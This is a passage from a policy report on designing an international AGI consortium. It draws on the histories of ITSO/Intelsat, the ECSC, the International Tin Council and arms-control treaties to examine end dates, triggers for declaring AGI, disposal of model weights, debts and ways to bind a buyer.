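ITSO then nearly ran out of money. In 2021 and 2022 some of its members, who were supposed to pay nothing, contributed about $111,000 to keep it open. Its head at the time told them Intelsat would repay them, but no later funding agreement has covered the debt. The contingency fund is still empty, and Brazil-David's report finds no clear legal basis for demanding more money. The only formal remedy in the Public Services Agreement is arbitration, which ITSO could not currently afford.

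In later years Intelsat also stopped honouring an agreement the members had reached at an earlier Assembly on what it should report. ITSO described its last funding deal with Intelsat, signed two weeks before the SES takeover, as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The deal fell $356,000 short of the budget the members had approved. Intelsat switched to paying in monthly instalments and missed the first one.

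Nearly all of this account comes from ITSO, which had a grievance and was about to negotiate with a new owner. ITSO says it never learned why Intelsat changed course. Intelsat might have defended the cut by pointing out that it was less than a year from bankruptcy at the time, and that ITSO had less to supervise because the last lifeline contracts were running out. The agreement also left the amount to negotiation and did not tie it to the budget the Assembly approved. But the negotiators were supposed to base the figure on what ITSO had spent in its first twelve years, which is hard to reconcile with a drastic cut. ITSO writes as if it would have won the arbitration, and it might have, but no arbitrator ever ruled on the dispute.

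### Could a bankrupt Intelsat drop its duties?

According to ITSO, Intelsat claimed during its bankruptcy that it had the right to drop the Public Services Agreement. American law lets a bankrupt company reject an "executory" contract if the court agrees. Roughly, a contract is executory when both sides still have important duties to perform. For example, a bankrupt restaurant chain could reject a ten-year contract to buy fish at a high price. The supplier could claim damages, but as an unsecured creditor it might receive only a few cents on the dollar.

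If the court had treated the Public Services Agreement the same way, Intelsat could have stopped funding ITSO. ITSO feared that Intelsat could also escape its duties to provide coverage and equal access.

ITSO's best argument is that only Intelsat still has duties to perform under the agreement. The old organization handed over its satellites in 2001, and the agreement describes the company's public duties as "the consideration for the transfer". On this reading, ITSO had done its part on the first day. Intelsat could have pointed to ITSO's continuing tasks under the agreement, such as deciding which countries qualified for lifeline contracts and helping to settle their disputes. But ITSO did that work for the customers rather than for Intelsat, and little of it remained by 2020.

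ITSO's other arguments are more uneven. It notes that the treaty calls the agreement a "legally binding instrument" and not a commercial contract, which helps its case. It also points out that governments settled the terms, that Intelsat has no right to terminate, and that Kullman signed for both sides. But many ordinary contracts have no termination clause. And if Kullman's signing for both sides makes the document less like a contract, a court might also question whether it binds the company at all.

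Winning the point might also have helped ITSO less than it seems to expect. A contract cannot be rejected if one party has already done everything it promised, but that party often holds only a claim against the bankrupt company, which the court can reduce along with the other debts. To preserve the duties in full, ITSO would probably have needed to show that they were conditions imposed by treaty and by licence on Intelsat's use of its frequencies, rather than just obligations the company owed.

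No court decided any of this, and Intelsat left bankruptcy in 2022 with the agreement still in force. The most likely reason is its American licences. In March 2007 the State Department had recommended licence conditions that would require Intelsat to remain a party to the agreement and would recognize a successor only if it had taken on the same duties. The FCC added conditions to some of Intelsat's satellite licences in 2008, after a petition from ITSO. Rejecting the agreement would have put those licences at risk, and a satellite company without licences has little to offer its creditors. This explanation is an inference, since ITSO says only that Intelsat's efforts "were ultimately unsuccessful".

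The question of whether the agreement is executory could return with the next bankruptcy, and only a court can settle it. In 2025 ITSO's working group asked for a paper giving all the reasons why the agreement should never count as executory. ITSO's *AP 42 1E Tentative Agenda* (2025), for the Assembly of autumn 2026, therefore lists a legal opinion on "why" it is not, but the version of the agenda in ITSO's *Convening letter AP 42* (2025) lists an analysis of "whether" it is. The analysis would be more useful to the members, who need to know how likely they are to lose.

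### What Katkin expected

Katkin considered an Intelsat bankruptcy fifteen years before it happened and concluded, for three reasons, that the service duties would survive. The lifeline contracts might be leases on satellite capacity, which a buyer would have to respect. If they were executory contracts, they would normally stay in force. Katkin also argued that the FCC should refuse to transfer the licences to anyone who would not honour the contracts.

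The first two were never tested, because the lifeline contracts expired the year before Intelsat filed for bankruptcy. The second was weak anyway. The rule Katkin relied on stops a contract from ending merely because one side has gone bankrupt, but the bankrupt company can still reject the contract. He also found it reassuring that the lifeline contracts did not require Intelsat to pay anyone. The contract Intelsat tried to get out of was the Public Services Agreement, which did require payments.

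His third reason has held up much better. He expected the satellites to keep working whoever owned them, and they did. When the FCC approved the transfer to Intelsat's creditors in 2022, the conditions relating to ITSO stayed on the licences. He was right about global service, and the licences were the part of his argument that mattered. He did not foresee that the supervisor would survive with almost no money.

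### The Common Heritage

The licences matter because a satellite needs an orbital position and frequencies on which it will not interfere with its neighbours. Only states can register these with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that keeps the master list. The United States and the United Kingdom hold the registrations for the positions that Intelsat inherited from the consortium. ITSO's members call these positions and frequencies their Common Heritage and regard them as lent to the company, not sold.

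In March 2007, the same month as the State Department's recommendation, the members adopted a treaty amendment to protect them. Under the amendment, if Intelsat or any later user gives up a frequency, uses it in a way the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy, the United States and the United Kingdom may authorize only companies that have signed a public services agreement with ITSO to use the frequency. If Intelsat had been sold in pieces, each buyer would have had to accept the public duties before using its share of the frequencies.

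The FCC took about a year to put its conditions into the licences. The members had to ratify the treaty amendment, which took effect on 16 January 2017, nearly ten years after they adopted it. Intelsat went bankrupt just over three years later, which met one of the amendment's conditions. This seems to have had little effect, because Intelsat was still a party to the Public Services Agreement and could keep using the frequencies. The amendment would have mattered a great deal if the company had managed to reject the agreement.

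ITSO cannot itself enforce the amendment, because it issues no licences. Before either government sends the ITU certain notices about a Common Heritage frequency, it must tell ITSO what it plans to send and whether this could harm global connectivity or lifeline users. If ITSO objects, it can ask for a meeting, but the government decides. If ITSO does not reply within thirty days, the government may go ahead.

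The members could also lose a position without anyone breaking the rules. When a company stops using a frequency, the registering state can suspend the registration for a limited time. If no satellite takes over, the ITU may delete the entry, and another country can file for the position. ITSO therefore wants both governments to warn it earlier so that it can find another operator, and it has drafted a model agreement for such operators. Under it, a company with a single satellite would promise only to contribute to global coverage, but would have the same duty as Intelsat not to discriminate. In 2018 the members authorized ITSO's head to sign such agreements, but no other operator appears to have signed one.

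### The SES takeover

SES needed the FCC's permission to buy Intelsat, which gave ITSO a rare chance to make requests. ITSO did not oppose the deal, and told the FCC that the takeover could strengthen the service if SES provided proper funding and the licence conditions stayed in place.

ITSO got part of what it wanted from the FCC, which ruled in July 2025 that the takeover changed neither Intelsat's duties nor the conditions on its licences. SES and Intelsat also affirmed that Intelsat and any successor would remain parties to the Public Services Agreement, which is the clearest public statement of the company's position. On funding, the FCC said only that the treaty leaves the matter to the agreement, and that the agreement provides for arbitration. It did not discuss whether ITSO could pay for arbitration.

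In the same ruling, the FCC protected American interests much more firmly. SES had signed a national security agreement with the US government, and the FCC wrote that any failure to comply with it would be grounds for terminating the licences without further action. Breaking the ITSO conditions could presumably have serious consequences too, but the FCC did not specify them.

In its ruling, the FCC treats Intelsat as the company that holds the licences and owes the public duties, and SES as its new owner. ITSO reads the ruling more broadly. Its working papers say the FCC confirmed that SES itself is fully subject to the duties, and its *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) calls SES the successor to Intelsat's obligations. Frédéric Schmitt shares the FCC's view in *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*, which appeared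 in the French trade publication Télé Satellite et Numérique in October 2026. He writes that under American law the duties rest on the Intelsat subsidiary alone.

The distinction could become important because a company that buys another's shares does not normally take over its contracts. A duty that belongs to one subsidiary and one set of frequencies would not follow the business if the business moved. SES could let Intelsat's fleet age, put its new satellites in positions registered elsewhere, and leave the subsidiary with all of the duties and fewer and fewer customers, though there is no sign that it plans to.

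Another gap concerns British law. As of October 2025, the United States had confirmed that the duties attached to its registrations would survive a change of owner, but the United Kingdom had not yet done the same for its own. ITSO's paper on the takeover, dated four months later, quotes only the American ruling.

SES has treated ITSO better than Intelsat did. It replaced the one-year deal with a three-year one at $1.2 million, paid quarterly, although it had no obligation to reopen the agreement Intelsat had signed. According to ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 5 Final Report* (2026), Brazil-David told the members' working group in 2025 that her first talks with SES had been constructive, and acknowledged the company's financial constraints after the purchase. SES and ITSO also signed a cooperation agreement in December 2025, which ITSO (2026) says dealt with many of the members' earlier concerns.

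SES's new payment is still low. The members had approved $1.355 million for fiscal 2026 and set a minimum of $1.3 million for years with an Assembly and $1.2 million for other years. Those minimums rise with inflation, but SES's payment does not. After inflation, it is worth about half of what ITSO had in 2001.

ITSO could have used the friendlier mood to seek a better contract, although the better time to bargain was before the FCC approved the takeover. Its advisers had suggested fines for poor performance, clearer rules on information and faster arbitration. In ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026), Brazil-David recommended waiting until the relationship had matured, partly because any change needs SES's consent and SES has no strong reason to give it. That is realistic, but it leaves ITSO relying on SES's present management, much as it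 relied on Intelsat's before 2019.

The forty-second Assembly met in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026. Representatives of 85 of the 149 member states attended, according to ITSO's *News and Events*. Schmitt reports that the Assembly confirmed SES's commitment to maintain ITSO from 2026 to 2028, and that the members closely examined Intelsat's statements of intent, which the United States supported. ITSO's income after 2028 is not settled.

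### Licences, contracts, oversight and goodwill

The licence conditions worked best. They probably kept Intelsat in the Public Services Agreement during its bankruptcy, and they have since survived two changes of owner. They worked because the company could not do business without the licences and because a government with real power had written the public duties into them.

They did nothing for ITSO's income. Even if the FCC had wanted to help, its power over a bankrupt company is limited. In a 2003 case about the mobile operator NextWave, the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences merely because the company had failed to pay for them. A court might treat unpaid contributions to ITSO similarly, though probably not a refusal to serve a country.

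The contract terms worked only as well as they could be enforced. The lifeline contracts, which named a customer and a price, seem to have worked until they expired. The promise to negotiate ITSO's funding in good faith had little effect once Intelsat no longer wanted to pay. Arbitration might have enforced that promise, but a single case emptied the fund, and a bankruptcy filing was enough to stop the arbitration.

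Oversight by ITSO is the hardest of the four duties to assess. ITSO helped lifeline customers in the early years, and its petition to the FCC, which led to the licence conditions, may be the most useful thing it has done. From 2019 it had too little money and information to supervise anyone properly. Its funding had depended on goodwill until then, and does so again now, but ITSO could do little when that goodwill lapsed.

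A public duty enforced through a licence also depends on the government that issues the licence. Cuba, Iran and North Korea all belong to ITSO, and Katkin asked whether the United States could use its authority over Intelsat to cut such countries off. He concluded that American law at the time strongly protected service to every country, and that trade commitments would make this difficult to change, but that Congress could change it. An AGI consortium that sold its models to an American company would face the same difficulty. The buyer might need a US licence to operate, so a public duty written into that licence would be very strong, but only while the US government chose to keep it there.

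## Should the consortium have an end date, and what should trigger it?

The founders of an AGI consortium could set it up for a fixed term, promise to renegotiate it by a certain date, tie its end to a condition such as the arrival of AGI, or let it run indefinitely. These designs have different consequences if the members cannot agree on what comes next, and a member that would benefit from a deadlock has a reason to stall.

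| Design | If the members agree on nothing new | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The treaty lapses, along with its limit on members' own training | Whoever is best placed to build AGI alone |
| Renegotiation date | The old terms usually continue | Whoever has the most votes under the old terms |
| End tied to a condition | The treaty continues until someone rules that the condition holds | Members who like the old terms, if they can delay the ruling |
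| Unlimited duration | The treaty continues | Whoever has the most votes; the others can only seek an amendment or leave |

Under MacAskill's voting shares, the United States would probably gain by stalling in all four cases, because it would have a majority of the votes and the best chance of building AGI alone. An end date would therefore do little for the smaller members unless they also negotiated what happens when it passes.

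Nuclear treaties show how much it matters what happens by default when a term ends. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it just before it was due to expire in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty and its limits expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required a conference after 25 years to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse. In 1995 the members made it permanent. The states without nuclear weapons got new promises on disarmament in return, but since then they have had no deadline to use in bargaining.

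Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 set a date but did not force a choice when it arrived, so the American majority lasted three years past it. ITSO likewise continued after its guaranteed twelve years because its members did not vote to close it. An end tied to a condition has much less precedent. Finke surveyed several arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified a condition for ending the whole treaty.

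### A treaty that expired on schedule

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) is a rare example of a major international organization that ended on the date its founders had chosen. Six countries, including France and West Germany, pooled their coal and steel industries under common institutions in 1952. Their treaty had a fifty-year term and expired on 23 July 2002. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* borrows the ECSC's decision-making process for a proposed body that would control computing power, but the way the ECSC ended is more relevant here.

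Preparations began about ten years before the expiry. Pappalardo's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* describes how the member states decided in the early 1990s to move the Community's work gradually into the broader European Community (EC), to which they all belonged. The two already shared nearly all their institutions. The only one that belonged to the ECSC alone, the Consultative Committee, closed on 27 June 2002, and the EC's Economic and Social Committee took over its work. Most of the officials had worked for a shared Commission since 1967, so the expiry probably put few of them out of a job.

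The ECSC's functions were split up. The ECSC had banned most state aid to steel companies, with exceptions such as research. The Commission proposed putting the industry under the same aid rules as other sectors, according to CORDIS's *State aid to steel R&D subject to new rules*. A separate regulation extended steel companies' duty to report statistics until the end of the year.

The Community also left net assets of about €1.6 billion. Coal and steel companies had paid for these through a levy that ended in 1997. A British minister told Parliament in 2000 that both industries supported spending the money on research for their sectors (Hansard, 2000). The member states put the assets into a research fund and agreed that only a unanimous decision could change its purpose. Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) put the expected interest at €60 million a year.

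Even this amicable ending ran into legal trouble. The EU Council's lawyers advised that the EC's treaty gave no basis for taking over the ECSC's money, so the governments added a protocol to the Treaty of Nice. Irish voters rejected that treaty, and it did not take effect until February 2003, six months after the ECSC expired. The governments covered the gap with a temporary decision that put the Commission in charge of the funds. Under a draft published in Times Higher Education (*Draft decision on future of research on coal and steel*), the member states would not have to cover any losses in the meantime.

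A six-month gap in ownership was a nuisance for a research fund but could be dangerous for model weights. An AGI treaty should therefore name a caretaker from the start, with authority to hold the assets but not to use them for anything new.

The ECSC is otherwise an easy case. A successor with the same members was ready to take over, and no government could gain much by stalling, because coal and steel mattered far less in 2002 than in 1952. It is good evidence that a long-planned expiry can be orderly when nobody wants to fight over the assets, but it is little help in predicting how a consortium would end if its main asset were worth more on the last day than ever before, as may be the case here.

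### The 2045 clause

Under MacAskill's draft, definitive arrangements must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If A is the year in which AGI arrives, the deadline is

D = min(A + 5, 2045).

If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. The 2045 date matters only if AGI arrives after 2040 or if the members never accept that it has arrived. In the second case, the date is a useful backstop because it limits what any member can gain by denying AGI's arrival. But if AGI arrived in 2030 and the United States blocked a ruling that it had, the country could still keep its majority until 2045, ten years past the intended deadline.

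The draft sets no default if the talks fail. It could be read to mean that the interim terms continue, as Intelsat's did, with 52% of the equity still American-owned. It could also be read to mean that the interim treaty expires, which would end the limit on training and leave it unclear who controls an organization that still owns the models. A government's lawyers would presumably choose whichever reading suited it. The United States could also amend the clause to move the date for as long as it had two thirds of the votes, as it would at the start.

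The definition of AGI may also start the clock too late. It covers "essentially all economically useful tasks", which, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing. An AI that could do nearly all AI research but no plumbing would not count. By the time robots could do this physical work, the project might have had such an AI for several years, and the balance of power among the members could have changed completely. The 2025 Forethought report's definition, which covers only mental work, would start the clock sooner.

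The Forethought note lists five aims for an international project in roughly descending order of importance, with political feasibility first and avoiding locked-in decisions, where possible, last. That ranking may explain why the draft includes a promise to renegotiate but nothing to protect it. MacAskill could reasonably reply that a stronger clause would discourage the United States from joining, and that the treaty can't protect anyone if it isn't signed.

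### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Under the draft, an expert committee would decide "if necessary" when a system had crossed the threshold. The draft does not specify who appoints the experts, what evidence they must consider or whether anyone can appeal. Appointing the experts is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could choose the whole committee with its own votes. The United States could probably also decide that no ruling was necessary yet.

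Events in September 2026 suggest what arguments the committee would face. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no particular definition or test in either statement and noted that no generally accepted test exists. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) took Brockman to be using OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems generally smarter than humans.

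Huang was not a neutral judge, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained the model. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he had declared AGI twice before, and in March had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that, by a stricter standard based on what a well-educated adult can do, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, although Astra did very well on its reasoning test.

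A competent committee using MacAskill's definition would almost certainly have ruled that Astra was not AGI. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, which is far short of doing essentially all useful work more cheaply than people. A system that met the standard for 95% of jobs would be harder to rule on, because the committee would have to decide what "essentially" means. Huang had a commercial interest in an early declaration. In the consortium, the United States would want a late ruling, while members hoping for more votes would want an early one.

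A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used a similar trigger. Originally, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and doing so would have reduced Microsoft's rights to its technology. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* reports that in October 2025 the companies changed the contract to require an independent panel to confirm any declaration. Under the new terms, which have the same structure as MacAskill's clause, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

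OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, according to programmer Simon Willison's history of it. OpenAI (2026) said the amended agreement offered greater predictability. This was one commercial contract, and the companies may have had other reasons for changing it. But they had money and good lawyers, and had already tried once to fix the trigger. If the old clause had still been in force in September, Brockman's remark could have started an expensive dispute.

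An AGI treaty could define its trigger without using the term "AGI". The countdown to the consortium's end might start when the project's models do half of the project's research, or when the project trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation. Members could still argue about how to measure the first, and the second is a poor guide to ability, but outside auditors would have something definite to check. If the treaty included both triggers and whichever came first started the countdown, it would be harder for one member to block.

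### Finke's conditions

Finke's paper is the most systematic study of how an AI agreement should end, but it is about limiting AI development. He assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train any one model, and asks when they should raise or remove the cap. He treats a global AI project only as one possible condition for relaxing the limits, and developers outside the project would still be bound by the original limits.

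He proposes four criteria for judging a condition. Accuracy means that it tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it holds. A good condition should also preserve members' sovereignty and have a successful precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives his ratings, with the criteria in that order:

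| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
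| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers technical safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it yet. Some of the ratings are debatable. For instance, anyone can verify that a global project exists, but Finke's version of that condition, taken from Scher and colleagues, also requires the project to proceed "with due caution", which would be much harder to verify.

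He suggests that governments could ask an expert council either to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe or to judge solutions to specific problems. Governments would be more likely to reject an overall estimate, because their own view of the risks might differ from the council's. Specific tests can mislead too. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first trial would have done so too early.

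Because nobody can specify a good condition today, Finke recommends a temporary agreement that allows time to write one. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. He argues that AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits should apply from the start while a new organization works out when to relax them. The organization's proposals would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The agreement would end after five years, but if the members could not accept the proposals by then, they could agree to extend it by two years.

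Several parts of this apply to a joint project. A consortium needs a test that members cannot easily manipulate. It could also set up a small office on its first day to draft the definitive arrangements, so that the talks would not start from nothing. Finke also suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the move to the next phase, so that no single government could block it.

Finke's default, that the agreement ends after five years unless its members agree to extend it, would work badly for a consortium. A member that wanted the limits to end would only have to refuse an extension. Everyone would then be free to train again, as under a treaty that only limits training, but consortium members would also be left with jointly owned models and data centres and no agreed way to run them. Finke does not explain why the term should be five years rather than three or eight, and a joint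 project has no particular reason to adopt his number.

### The race before the deadline

Finke notes that a known end date gives lobbyists something to organize around and lets developers who expect the limit to lapse spend its last years preparing for a sprint. Japan made such preparations before the Washington Naval Treaty ended. It gave notice in December 1934, so everyone knew the treaty would end two years later. Japanese designers were already working on the Yamato class, battleships far above the treaty's size limit, and the shipyard began building the first in November 1937.

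The same danger applies to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction. The deal would let companies in many countries keep developing AI under shared rules, so it is not a joint project either. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, reports a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years.

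If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.7% a year, because 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. The chance of serious trouble would then be about 29% over Finke's five years, 38% over seven, and 65% over the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045. These figures rest on one person's guess about two rivals. Allies might hold together better, and a breakthrough could concentrate most of the danger in a single year.

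If the deal broke down, the world could be worse off than if there had never been one, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. That period would therefore be about 25 times (5²) faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that might once have taken a year could take a day. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden techniques ready to use.

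In the scenario, the two sides agree on a fallback in advance. If the deal fails, each side destroys the computing power that the other has built since the deal began, and both return to smaller "cold storage" reserves that preserve roughly the original balance. Forethought doubts that they would go through with it. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to accept losing its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and the economic damage would be enormous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal.

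An AGI consortium would build up the same kind of stockpile, since MacAskill wants it to fund training runs several times larger than would otherwise happen. The longer it lasted, the more dangerous an abrupt end would be, which is a strong argument against a fixed term after which everything lapses at once.

### Separate dates for votes and limits

The case for an end date is also strong. The founders would be writing rules for a technology they do not yet understand, on terms the United States could largely dictate. A permanent treaty could preserve a 52% American voting share long after the reasons for it had gone. This objection applies to the voting shares, whereas the fear of a race is mostly about the limit on training, so the shares and the limit do not have to expire together.

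A treaty could keep the training limit in force until the members voted to change it, but let the voting shares expire on a fixed date. If the members had not agreed on new shares by then, a default would apply, such as the 40% cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973. The United States would have little reason to accept an offer of 45% if failed talks left it with 52%, but much more reason if they left it with 40%. The default would therefore give the United States, the member most able to stall, a reason to reach an agreement.

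The United States might refuse to sign such a clause, or might ignore it after a breakthrough. Holding the first review before AGI arrives, perhaps three years after the treaty takes effect, would make the clause harder to ignore because the allies' chips and money would still matter. Later reviews could follow every two or three years. Each would give lobbyists another opening, but less would depend on any single review, and members would have less reason to spend years preparing for one date. No AI agreement has tried an automatic loss of votes, so nobody knows whether a dominant member would accept or respect one.

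## If the consortium is closed or sold, what should happen to its models, profits and duties?

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, passing the consortium's models to a private company is a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes. The draft has no provision for the models if the members close the project without a buyer.

The draft also omits most of the terms of a sale. It sets no method for fixing a price and does not limit who may bid. The obvious buyer would be the company that developed the models under contract, which would know their value much better than the governments would.

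The 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing could also cause a dispute. Forethought divides half of it equally among them and half by population. If the project sold for $1 trillion and 150 countries qualified, each would receive about $333 million from the equal half, and a country with 1% of their combined population would receive another $500 million. But the treaty text lists only "a fraction of the profits" among the benefits for non-members. A government that wanted to keep the money could argue that the proceeds of a sale are not profits. The members could also vote shortly before the sale that a country was no longer in good standing.

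The draft's safety rules bind the consortium but not a later owner. They include a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie safety measures to what a model can do), a ban on making the AI loyal to any single country or person, and a promise to non-members not to use AI against their sovereignty. Unless the sale contract repeated these rules, the buyer could immediately retrain the model without following them.

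### What to do with the weights

If the members close the project, they have at least five options for the model weights. Nobody has had to dispose of a jointly owned frontier model, so the comparison below rests on reasoning rather than experience.

| Option | Main risk | What the members could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every copy | A member with a hidden copy has the only one | That no other copy exists |
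| Hold the weights in escrow, encrypted and unused | Someone steals them or corrupts the custodian | That no copy exists outside escrow |
| Give each founder a copy | The founders race one another | What each founder does with its copy |
| Publish them | Anyone can misuse them, and nobody can take them back | Who is using them, and for what |
| Give them to one member | That member gains power over the rest | Whether it keeps its promises |

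Destroying the models is the safest option only if every founder complies. If eight founding governments deleted the models and the ninth kept copies, the eight would have given the ninth a monopoly. Inspectors who watch a company wipe its disks still can't show that no other copies exist.

Escrow deals with cheating better than destruction does. A custodian would store the encrypted weights, and the founding members would hold shares of the key. If evidence emerged that one member was running a secret copy, the others could unlock the stored one, so the cheater would gain less. But the model would still exist. Destruction would be better if the members closed the project because the model itself was dangerous. A government would also have less reason to keep a secret copy of a model that it could not control.

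Giving every founder a copy of the models would be the most equal division, but it would start the race the consortium was meant to prevent, with the United States holding half the chips. Publication might suit an old model that several competitors had already overtaken. If everything went to one member, that member would almost certainly be the United States, and the other founders would have paid for an American monopoly.

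Escrow therefore seems the best default, with a separate vote needed to destroy a model.

### The Tin Council's debts

The members would also have to deal with the consortium's debts. When the International Tin Council became insolvent in 1985, its treaty did not settle who would pay its debts.

Governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries set up the International Tin Council in 1956 to steady the price of tin. When the price fell too low, the council's manager bought tin, and by the 1980s he relied heavily on credit and futures contracts to do so. The credit ran out in October 1985. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) reports that the council had liabilities of £900 million, or about $1.4 billion, to banks and metal brokers.

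Its members disagreed about what they owed. In March 1986 the British government said it would not take over the debts alone and blamed some producer countries for the failure of a rescue plan (Hansard, 1986). In April, Lord Williams of Elvel was still asking in Parliament whether each government was liable for the whole debt or only its own share (Hansard, 1986).

The creditors asked the English High Court to wind up the council like a bankrupt company, but the judge held that he had no power to wind up an international organization. They also asked for a receiver who could demand money from the members, but the courts refused because this would have meant interpreting a treaty between states. Finally, they sued the member governments directly. The Court of Appeal rejected that claim by two to one, and the creditors lost their final appeal in October 1989.

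Lord Templeman gave the main reasons in the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). The council was a legal person separate from its members, and only the council had signed the contracts. British courts also could not enforce a treaty that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. He also objected on practical grounds that if every member were liable for the whole debt, the creditors would collect all of it from the United Kingdom, which could not use its own courts to make the 22 other states and the European Economic Community pay their shares.

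By then the creditors were claiming £513 million. In December 1989 they settled for £182.5 million, about 36% of that, after Britain and Japan offered to pay more than their proportionate shares. Hansard (1990) puts the British contribution at no more than £31.79 million. No government admitted liability. Mallory thinks the creditors were partly to blame, because many kept doing business with the council after official warnings. He also doubts that the banks believed governments would cover the council's debts, since the banks had demanded tin worth 125% of their loans as security.

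An AGI consortium could leave much larger debts than the Tin Council did. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the smaller figure is about 300 times the Tin Council's liabilities, before adjusting for inflation.

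If the consortium closed with $417 billion of such commitments and the members split them by equity, the United States would owe $217 billion and the other eight founders would together owe $63 billion. The countries that had received the reserved 10% as a reward for not training large models would owe $42 billion, and they would presumably refuse to pay.

The founders could not count on the English ruling to protect them. It depended on a British order about the council's legal status, and Lord Templeman accepted that in some countries the members of some corporations are liable for the corporations' debts. The AGI draft does not specify a headquarters, so nobody can predict which country's courts would hear a case.

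Governments avoided the problem in the council's successor by limiting what it could do. Under Tractatenblad's *Terms of Reference of the International Tin Study Group* (1990), it may collect statistics and hold consultations, but it may not trade in tin or take on financial obligations to do so. An AGI consortium would need very large contracts, so it would have to share the risk instead. SUNS (1987) describes one design, an international Common Fund that would have required commodity agreements to back their operations with one third cash and two thirds government guarantees. World Bank members similarly pay in part of their capital and promise the rest in case the bank cannot meet its debts. If every contract set a fixed limit on each government's liability, lenders would know how much they could recover.

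The treaty should also forbid the consortium from using model weights as collateral for loans. The Tin Council's banks ended up with stocks of tin, which they could only sell, but a bank that took possession of a frontier model could run it or sell it to anyone.

Mallory also blames the council's voting rules. Most decisions needed two thirds of the producers' votes and two thirds of the consumers' votes, so a large member could block almost any change, including a rescue. A supermajority rule in the AGI treaty would protect members from a hasty sale, but it could also prevent an orderly closure while there was still money to pay for one. The treaty could avoid this by letting a caretaker take over automatically once cash fell below a set level.

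### Ways to bind a buyer

If the members sold the project, they could impose public duties on the buyer by contract. As with Intelsat, the contract would be much stronger if the buyer's licence to operate depended on it.

An AGI consortium could create such a licence by leaving its power to approve large training runs with a residual organization after a sale. The buyer would then need approval for each new large model, and the organization could make performing the public duties a condition of approval. That way, the duties would cover the buyer's later models as well as the ones it bought. But the organization would still need the government of the country where the data centres are to enforce its decisions.

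A special share, like the ones at Inmarsat and Eutelsat, lets its holder block a company's actions but not compel them. It would therefore work better for enforcing a ban on reselling the weights than for enforcing a duty to serve poor countries.

An ownership cap limits how much of the company any one investor can hold. Inmarsat's cap did not stop two private equity firms from buying control within five years of its privatization. A cap in the treaty or the licence would be harder for shareholders to remove, but it would not reduce pressure from the government of the country where the company operates.

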